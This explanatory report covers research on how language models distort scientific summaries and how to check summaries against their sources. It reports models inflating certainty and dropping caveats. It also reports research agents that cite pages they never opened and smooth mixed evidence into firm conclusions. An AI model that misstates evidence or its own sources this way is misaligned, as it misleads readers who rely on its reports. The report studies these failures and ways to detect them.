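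A word can become more likely simply because it has just appeared, whether or not the prompt forbids it. Mann and colleagues could not separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it, because their control prompts left out the whole instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares the two. The researchers measured how well they could recover a concept from a model's internal representation of a prompt. A forbidden concept was usually much easier to recover than one that the prompt never mentioned, but harder to recover than one that it mentioned without a ban. If ironic rebound in the strong sense had occurred, the forbidden concept would have been the easiest of the three to recover. Some individual components of the models did show that pattern, so the researchers do not rule out strong rebound in more demanding settings.

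Neither experiment involved summaries. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracy also differs from forbidding a word, since to fail the model would have to write inaccurate sentences, not just repeat the word "inaccuracy". The evidence for avoiding that particular accuracy prompt with models like DeepSeek is stronger than the evidence for avoiding all prohibitions.

### Instructions to preserve certainty

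Belem and colleagues tried three short instructions on their scientific sentences. They first told models to preserve the meaning of the original, then added "Do not hallucinate", and finally added "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." The table gives the average percentage of sentences whose certainty changed, across the five models in their main experiment:

| Task | No added instruction | All three instructions |
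|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50.6 | 40.1 |
| News rewrite | 64.3 | 41.9 |

The improvement was larger for news rewrites than for paraphrases. Without the instructions, news rewrites changed certainty about 14 percentage points more often, and with them the gap was under two points. Models can evidently write in a news style without most of the extra distortion.

Only the certainty instruction removed the upward bias. With no added instruction, the ratio of inflation to deflation was 1.4 for paraphrases and 1.6 for news. The first two instructions reduced changes in both directions by similar proportions, so the imbalance remained. The certainty instruction brought the ratio close to 1 or below it. Belem and colleagues always added it to the other two, so they did not measure how well it works alone.

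With all three instructions, about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their sources in how certain they sounded. Judging error probably accounts for some of these. The paraphrasing prompt also kept its rule against copying phrases, which made it harder for models to follow the new instruction.

Equal numbers of increases and decreases don't make the individual rewrites accurate. Suppose that a model summarizes ten findings about sleeping pills, five of them well established and five tentative. It makes two of the tentative findings sound established and two of the established ones sound tentative. The summaries still describe five findings of each kind, and the average change in certainty is zero:

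$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = 0, \qquad P(\delta \neq 0) = 0.4.$$

A doctor who relies on the five findings that sound established will rely on two that are tentative and overlook two that are established. Because these errors offset each other, the overall share of tentative findings is still right, but that does little to help someone who reads only one summary, since an opposite error in another summary doesn't correct the one they read.

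### Temperature

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. Temperature controls how these scores become probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A lower temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring one, which researchers call greedy decoding. Programmers can often set the temperature, but many chat websites do not let users change it.

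Peters and Chin-Yee found that generalized conclusions were less common in summaries written at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. They describe them as 76% less likely, but that figure is a reduction in odds. If 50% of summaries had generalized conclusions at 0.7, about 19% would at zero.

Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. Greedy decoding increased distortion in all five models, by 9% to 20%, with the largest increase in Llama 3.3. Most of the additional changes made sentences more certain.

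The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize an abstract | Paraphrase one sentence or rewrite it as news |
| Models | Models from 2025 or earlier whose temperature they could set | Five models run in 2026 |
| Settings compared | Temperature 0 and 0.7 | Greedy decoding and temperature 1, with the least likely words excluded |
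| Error | A generic, a present-tense result or a recommendation | Any change in certainty |
| Result at zero | Fewer errors | More errors |

Both results could hold for the same summary. Suppose the source says, "Veltamine may have shortened the time that patients took to fall asleep," and a model writes, "Veltamine shortened the time that patients took to fall asleep." The first study would count no overgeneralization because the summary keeps the past tense, but the second would count an increase in certainty.

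The formula suggests why a temperature of zero might help in one task and do harm in another. Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely wording even more likely, whether or not that wording is cautious. If a model gives "helps" a 60% chance and "may help" a 40% chance at a temperature of 1, "helps" will have about a 64% chance at 0.7 and will appear every time at zero. If "may help" is slightly more likely at 1, a temperature of zero will remove the error completely.

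When a model summarizes an abstract, the wording it is most likely to produce may often be the abstract's own, including the past tense. Belem and colleagues' paraphrasing prompt discouraged copying, so their models may have used familiar phrases with fewer hedges. This explanation fits earlier studies they mention, in which lower temperatures reduced other kinds of distortion when the task closely constrained the content, but nobody seems to have tested it. Researchers could generate summaries at several temperatures, with and without the rule against copying, and score each one for both scope and certainty.

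### Practices with less evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers automatically add an instruction to users' prompts so that models report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. The instruction would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, which depends mostly on tense, but lay readers seem to pay little attention to tense. It could also make summaries too narrow when the source makes a general claim, as most of the study's multidisciplinary abstracts did. An instruction to keep the source's tense would avoid that problem.

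Another approach is to have the model copy relevant quotations before it writes the summary, so that the original hedges and conditions appear just before it. Two experiments come close to testing this. GPT-3's summaries of what people said in news stories were slightly more consistent with the source when other software had first extracted each person's statements. In the Japanese video study, selecting sentences in their original wording did not significantly change how often hedges appeared, but the model missed most of the relevant sentences in the videos that a researcher checked. Extraction can therefore preserve hedges in the sentences it selects but lose caveats in the sentences it leaves out.

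Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tested a related idea in a pilot study that December. Six models summarized eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology with seven different prompts, producing 336 summaries. Four of the prompts repeated one or two sentences after the abstract. The researchers chose either "key" sentences, the ones closest in meaning to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion", or random ones from the rest of the abstract. They scored each summary's similarity to the abstract with six automatic measures:

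| Prompt | Average similarity to the abstract |
|---|---|
| "Summarise" and the abstract | 0.545 |
| One key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| One random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Repeating random sentences worked better than repeating key ones. Summaries were more similar to the two key sentences when two random sentences were repeated (0.502) than when the key sentences themselves were (0.411). This suggests that the extra text led models to copy more of the abstract in general, rather than focus on its most important parts. The most consistent gains were in the number of shared words, but a summary can share nearly all its words with an abstract and still omit "may". The pilot did not measure scope or certainty, so it does not show that repetition preserves caveats.

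Worked examples in the prompt might show a model more clearly what a faithful summary looks like. Belem and colleagues suggest examples that preserve the source's level of certainty, and Romanov and Niederer suggest several good and bad summaries from the relevant field. Neither team tested whether examples reduce overgeneralization or dropped caveats. Romanov and Niederer cite large gains on other tasks, including a rise in accuracy from 40% to 90% when a model was given 20 examples before classifying tissue samples. That gain may not carry over to summarization, where a text has many acceptable summaries rather than one correct label.

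A poor choice of examples could also create a new error. If the source is tentative in every example, a model might learn to add "may" to everything. The examples should therefore include a firm claim that stays firm:

| Source | Good summary | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|
| Veltamine may help adults over 60 fall asleep. | Adults over 60 might fall asleep sooner with veltamine. | Veltamine helps people fall asleep. |
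| Older sleeping pills cause falls. | Falls are a side effect of older sleeping pills. | Older sleeping pills may cause falls. |

A prompt can also require the model to fill in a form before it writes. For each claim, the form would have fields for the claim itself, who holds it, which conditions apply and how certain the holder is. A missing condition is easier to overlook in a paragraph than in a form with a field for it. A model might invent something to fill an empty field, so the form should allow "none stated" as an answer.

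No published trial appears to have tested a form with these four entries. *DistillNote* (2025) describes a similar method for hospital admission notes, in which four structured prompts each include one example of the desired output and a fifth combines the results. The examples show the required format and kind of content, but not how to keep a hedge. In Jaaouine and King's pilot, asking for five sections, from background to conclusion, did not significantly change how similar the summaries were to the abstracts. None of those sections was specifically for recording how certain a claim is or who holds it, so the result is only weak evidence about a form that includes those entries.

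### A sample prompt

The prompt below combines several of these practices. It is untested, and nobody has shown that it works better than a plain request.

> Summarize the text at the end of this message for someone who will not read the original. Complete three steps and show your work for each.
>
> **Step 1: Quotations.** Copy, word for word, the sentences that state the text's main claims. Choose up to five. Under each one, copy any other sentence that limits the claim, answers it or shows whose view it is. Look through the whole text, including headings, notes and the limitations section.
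>
> **Step 2: Form.** Fill in these four entries for each claim. Write "none stated" where the text gives no answer.
> - Claim: what the sentence states.
> - Holder: the author, or the person whose view the author reports.
> - Conditions: the group, period, comparison and assumptions that the claim depends on.
> - Certainty: the exact words that show how sure the holder is.
>
> **Step 3: Summary.** Use the form to write a summary of up to 150 words. Keep tentative claims tentative and firm claims firm. Keep the tense in which the text reports each result. Name the holder of any view that is not the author's. Include every condition that would change what a reader believes or does. If space runs out, leave out a whole claim and keep the conditions on the others.
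>
> Text: [paste the text here]

The prompt puts the instructions before the source material because of a small test by Romanov and Niederer. Accuracy at identifying a protocol was 0% over ten trials when the task came after the source material and 100% when it came first. They also advise using a separate conversation for each article. The prompt lists specific errors to avoid instead of forbidding inaccuracies in general, and it includes an instruction to keep firm claims firm so that the model doesn't hedge everything.

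For the short veltamine report about 212 adults with mild insomnia, a correct form would look like this:

| Claim | Holder | Conditions | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on veltamine fell asleep 11 minutes sooner. | The trial's authors | Adults over 60 with mild insomnia, nightly doses, compared with a placebo | None stated |
| Veltamine may help such patients. | The trial's authors | No other sedative | "suggests", "may" |
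| Veltamine should replace older sleeping pills. | Harlow | None stated | None stated |

For the third claim, the summary should also include the authors' remark that their trial did not test it, which the model should have copied in the first step. A good summary might read: "Adults over 60 with mild insomnia fell asleep 11 minutes sooner with nightly veltamine than with a placebo. The authors suggest that veltamine may help such patients if they take no other sedative. Harlow argues that it should replace older sleeping pills, but this trial did not test that claim."

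The prompt's main weakness is its first step, because if the model misses a caveat there, the form and the summary will probably omit it too. The limit of five claims may also be too low for a long essay, and the extra steps take more time and produce more text than many users want. To find out which parts are worth keeping, researchers could remove one at a time and compare the results with those from a plain request. They could use the same texts and several models, since a prompt that helps one model may make another worse.

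## Checking a summary against its source

Even the best instructions tested so far leave many errors, so a reader who needs to rely on a summary has to compare it with the source. A person or a model can do this in five steps:

1. **Split the summary into single claims.** Replace pronouns with names, and keep any words that show whose claim it is.
2. **Find the passage behind each claim.** If there is none, the model has added the claim.
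3. **Compare the claim with the passage.** Check the facts and numbers, then the scope, the certainty, the conditions and the holder.
4. **Work back from the source.** List its main caveats without looking at the summary, then look for each one in the summary.
5. **Correct the errors and check the new wording.** A correction can introduce a mistake of its own.

### A worked example

Here is part of an invented paper about another veltamine trial:

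> For 12 weeks, 340 adults over 60 with insomnia took 10 mg of veltamine, 20 mg or a placebo every night. Those on 20 mg woke less often than those on the placebo, but those on 10 mg did not, so the benefit may depend on the dose. Okafor argues that the drug is safe for long-term use. We did not follow patients after the trial, and nine of those on 20 mg reported dizziness.

A model summarizes it in 28 words:

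> Veltamine reduces night-time waking in adults over 60 with insomnia, and the benefit depends on the dose. The authors argue that the drug is safe for long-term use.

The first three steps produce this table:

| Claim | Passage | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Veltamine reduces night-time waking in adults over 60 with insomnia. | "Those on 20 mg woke less often than those on the placebo" | Scope: one trial's result has become a general claim. Conditions: the dose, the placebo and the 12 weeks have gone. |
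| The benefit depends on the dose. | "the benefit may depend on the dose" | Certainty: "may" has gone. |
| The authors argue that the drug is safe for long-term use. | "Okafor argues that the drug is safe for long-term use" | Holder: Okafor's view has become the authors' view. |

The fourth step starts with a list of the paper's caveats: the lower dose did not help, nobody followed the patients after 12 weeks, and nine patients reported dizziness. None of these is in the summary. The dizziness would be easy to miss without this step because it does not appear in the source passages for the three claims.

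A corrected summary could read, "Over 12 weeks, 20 mg of veltamine reduced night-time waking in adults over 60 with insomnia compared with a placebo. Nine patients on that dose reported dizziness." This version has 27 words, with room for the conditions because it leaves out Okafor's opinion and the tentative point about the dose.

### What a support check tests

Most automatic checkers use a simplified version of the first three steps. They split a summary into claims, find the closest passage for each, and ask a model whether the passage entails the claim, that is, whether the claim must be true if the passage is. Applied strictly, this test catches many overstatements. For example, "the benefit may depend on the dose" does not entail "the benefit depends on the dose", and a result from 340 patients does not entail a general claim about a drug.

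But a support check cannot find omissions. Suppose the model had written, "In a 12-week trial, some adults over 60 with insomnia woke less often on veltamine than others did on a placebo." The passage supports everything in this sentence, but the sentence omits the dizziness and the dose that did not work.

A support check can also pass a misattributed claim, especially if the software shortens "the authors argue that the drug is safe" to "the drug is safe" when it splits the summary. The software may then count the nearly identical words in the sentence about Okafor as support.

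Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose a test that helps with this problem if the checker includes in the claim who holds it. They count a statement $s$ as attributable to a passage $P$ if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to $P$, $s$". A hurried reader might accept "According to the paper, the drug is safe for long-term use", but "According to the paper, its authors argue that the drug is safe for long-term use" is plainly false if the paper makes no such argument. Rashkin and colleagues also rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone. For example, "he was 25 years old" becomes a sentence that names George Harrison and the album he had just released.

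Scoring rules can hide overgeneralization even when a checker notices it. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) uses a prompt that sorts claims into supported, neutral and contradictory. The prompt counts a reasonable general statement that is missing from the source but does not contradict it as neutral, and defines neutral as "NOT an error". "Overly strong generalizations" count as minor errors, alongside small rounding mistakes, so a summary could broaden several findings and still get a good score.

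*RIGOURATE* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score for how far a claim's wording exceeds the evidence. It compares claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the same paper. A tool like this could warn readers when a source's claims go beyond its evidence, which comparing the summary with the abstract would miss.

### Finding what is missing

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder omissions are to detect than other errors. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes summarizing medical consultations, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. A judge model read the consultation transcript and scored each note. The researchers tried eight designs, which varied what the judge checked,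 how it answered and how many times they asked it.

A good judge should score the flawed note below the same note without the flaw. When the flaw was added or altered content, the eight judge designs did so in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. They did so in 50% to 63% of pairs when the flaw was an omission, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt or combining several votes did not make the judge usable on single notes.

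Fox and colleagues had more success when, instead of asking a model "Is anything missing?", they had it list the facts in the transcript and check whether each was in the note. With separate requests for these steps, the method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of those without one. With a single request for all the steps, it flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. This result is the main reason to write down a source's caveats before looking for them in the summary.

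Even so, both versions missed most of the notes with omissions. They also failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The evidence comes from clinical notes, and the lead author works for Composo, which runs automatic evaluations of this kind.

Models also struggle to spot omissions when they have both the complete text and the shortened one. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that the task became harder when less text was missing. Performance improved substantially when the researchers put a placeholder wherever they had removed something. They suspect that attention, the mechanism that relates parts of a text to one another, represents gaps poorly. A summary has no placeholder where a caveat was dropped, but a list of caveats gives the model something specific to look for.

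*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for omissions without a judge model. It replaces one fact in the source with a similar but different one and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and stay about the same if it doesn't. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning can also affect the probability. With an adjustment for this, the method scored between 0.591 and 0.624, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

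A checker also has to decide which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, to learn which sentences from a patient's notes clinicians tended to include. The model then flags any such sentences missing from a new summary. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. Researchers could train a similar tool on papers and their abstracts, but it might learn to ignore the caveats that abstracts usually omit.

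### Checklists and debates

Several methods try to make a judge model more accurate by giving it more structure than a single question. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist of 30 model-written questions in five groups of six. One group concerns certainty and includes a question about omitted hedges such as "may" and "suggests". Other questions cover missing conditions and claims credited to the wrong source. The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10, and a small neural network trained on English examples turns the group averages into a verdict.

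Koupaee and colleagues had noticed that a model could often find an error in a summary once someone told it that the summary was unfaithful. They had four copies of Llama 3 70B debate whether a summary was faithful. They told two copies to start from the position that it was faithful and the other two from the position that it was unfaithful, regardless of the evidence. The copies argued for up to three rounds, and other copies decided the result if they still disagreed.

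The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of faithful summaries it accepts and the percentage of unfaithful ones it rejects. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Judge model | Summaries | One direct question | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Qwen3 235B | BBC news in eight languages | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| Checklist | GPT-OSS 120B | BBC news in eight languages | 74.5 | 74.8 |
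| Debate | Llama 3 70B | Meetings | 68.2 | 75.1 |
| Debate | Llama 3 70B | Media interviews | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Debate | Llama 3 70B | CNN news | 60.2 | 66.9 |
| Debate | Llama 3 70B | XSum news | 68.1 | 75.1 |

The checklist added almost nothing to the more accurate judge, so it may help less with strong models. The checklist doesn't depend much on the extra training, though, since Qwen's accuracy was 74.3% when it weighed its own answers instead of passing them to the neural network. All these scores measure general faithfulness, so they don't show how well the questions about certainty detect a missing hedge. The checklist also includes an open question about omitted conditions, a type that worked poorly in the clinical study.

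Most of the benefit of debate seems to come from the assigned positions. Without them, Koupaee and colleagues' debate was only 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points better than one direct question. In Sheth and colleagues' tests, an older debate method, ChatEval, scored 64.4% with Qwen, worse than the direct question. Debates with assigned positions found more errors but also raised more false alarms. They also take a lot of computation, since four copies debating for three rounds can require 12 responses before anyone decides the result.

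A debate can also identify summaries that have no clear verdict. Koupaee and colleagues gave the arguments to another model, which was told to label a sentence ambiguous if both sides had made a sound case. Its balanced accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 59.3% for a model given only a list of the types of ambiguity. A checker with this option can send doubtful sentences to a person instead of forcing a verdict.

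Belem and colleagues' judge model is a more direct option for checking certainty alone. It compares two texts in both orders and detected most deliberate changes. It could compare each claim with its passage in the third step of the procedure. Developers can also train checkers on planted errors. *InFi-Check* (2026) does this with summaries in which a model has turned a prediction into a statement of fact.

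### Links to source sentences

Some tools speed up the second step by linking each summary sentence to the passages that seem to support it. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) tested such links on summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023. Software chose the three source sentences closest in meaning to each summary sentence, and analysts judged whether they supported it.

The links worked better when other software first extracted important sentences and GPT-3.5 only paraphrased them. At least 74% of the links on news and cybersecurity texts then led to sentences that fully supported the summary, compared with 58.9% on short posts and news items about disasters. For news, analysts found that the linked sentences contradicted the summary in 5.6% of cases, compared with 13.3% when GPT-3.5 had summarized the full articles. The comparison favors the extracts because the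 software had only a few sentences to search.

When a summary was marked as contradicting its source, often the software had linked it to a sentence about a different date or a related subject. But the links also exposed a real change in certainty, where GPT-3.5 described a network as "highly likely" to be compromised and the source had only "likely". The study was small, and its annotators disagreed about what counted as a contradiction. On the cybersecurity texts, one analyst marked 16 contradictions and another marked none.

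Links only help readers who follow them. B and colleagues cite an experiment by Worledge and others that compared answers ranging from direct quotations to free paraphrases. People found answers more useful as they moved away from quotation, but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. The experiment doesn't show how often readers check a paraphrase without being asked.

Research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, often do not open the pages they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search excerpts for the rest. A link in such a report therefore does not show that the model has read the source.

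### The cost of an imperfect checker

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 24 claims, of which 16 are wrong and 8 are correct. Someone who rereads only the flagged claims does about a quarter of the work of rereading all 100 and reduces the number of errors from 20 to 4.

The value of a flag depends on how common errors are. If a share $p$ of claims are wrong, and the checker flags a share $d$ of the wrong claims and a share $f$ of the correct ones, then the share of flags that are right is

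$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

When 20 claims in 100 are wrong, 67% of the claims this checker flags are actual errors, but that share falls to 30% when only 5 in 100 are wrong. A checker that works well on poor summaries can therefore waste a lot of time on good ones, because most of the claims it flags there are correct.

Checkers for omissions are much weaker than this invented one. The table applies the rates from the clinical study to 100 notes, 20 of which lack an important fact:

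| Checker | Notes flagged | Correct flags | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general question, asked eight times | 34 | 8 | 12 |
| List of facts, separate requests | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| List of facts, single request | 12 | 7 | 13 |

The general question finds the most omissions, but three quarters of its flags are false. The lists produce fewer false alarms, so a flag from a list is worth following up. None of the three checks is reliable enough to justify trusting a note it hasn't flagged, because each misses at least 12 of the 20 omissions.

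### Checking and then rewriting

No published trial appears to have tested whether having a model correct the claims a checker flags reduces overgeneralization, lost caveats or misattribution in summaries of single papers. It could also introduce errors. In the first example above, a model that rewrote all 24 flagged claims would change 8 that were already correct, perhaps by adding hedges that the source does not contain.

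Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett came closest to such a trial in their study of research agents. They studied "smoothing", in which a report turns mixed or limited evidence into a firm conclusion. An ordinary support check can miss this, because one cited document may support a claim that another limits. They therefore used one agent to look for evidence supporting each claim and a "skeptic" to look for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

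Two people scored 73 of the claims by the same rules. The judge's score was within one point of the first person's for 93% of them. But when the judge scored a claim 3 or more, meaning it was materially smoothed, that person agreed only 62% of the time.

In one experiment, Singha Roy and colleagues gave the collected evidence back to the models and had them revise their reports. Quality scores rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when the models revised without the evidence. The scores were based on experts' criteria for a good report, so they do not show whether the revised claims were less overstated. The revised reports were also two to three times as long as the drafts, which gave them more room to meet the criteria.

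Another experiment did measure overstatement, but the models wrote new reports instead of correcting old ones. The researchers gave them the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. This table shows the percentage of claims with material smoothing:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29 | 61 |
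| Instructions only | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents only | 23 | 51 |
| Both | 12 | 25 |

The combination removed more than half of the smoothed claims for both models. This suggests that a model asked to correct a summary should have the full source, not only a list of flagged claims. In a direct trial, people would also need to recheck the corrected summaries without knowing which claims the checker had flagged, and count new errors as well as old ones.

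### Checks by people

People miss errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They found omissions about as often as other errors, however, so people may be most useful for the fourth step, where judge models do worst.

Checking every claim is often impractical, but anyone who intends to cite a claim should first read the passage it is based on. A reader who cannot find that passage should leave the claim out. The surrounding text also matters, because a heading or a later reply may show that the author rejects a claim that a single sentence seems to support. The limitations section is worth reading too.

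If the passage is still unclear, the reader can ask its author. A narrow question such as "Do you think this holds for people under 60?" is more useful than "Is this summary accurate?", because an author may approve of a summary's main point without noticing a missing "may". The author may have changed their mind since writing, as Carlsmith did about the risk from AI. Anyone who cites the answer should therefore distinguish it from what the author published.
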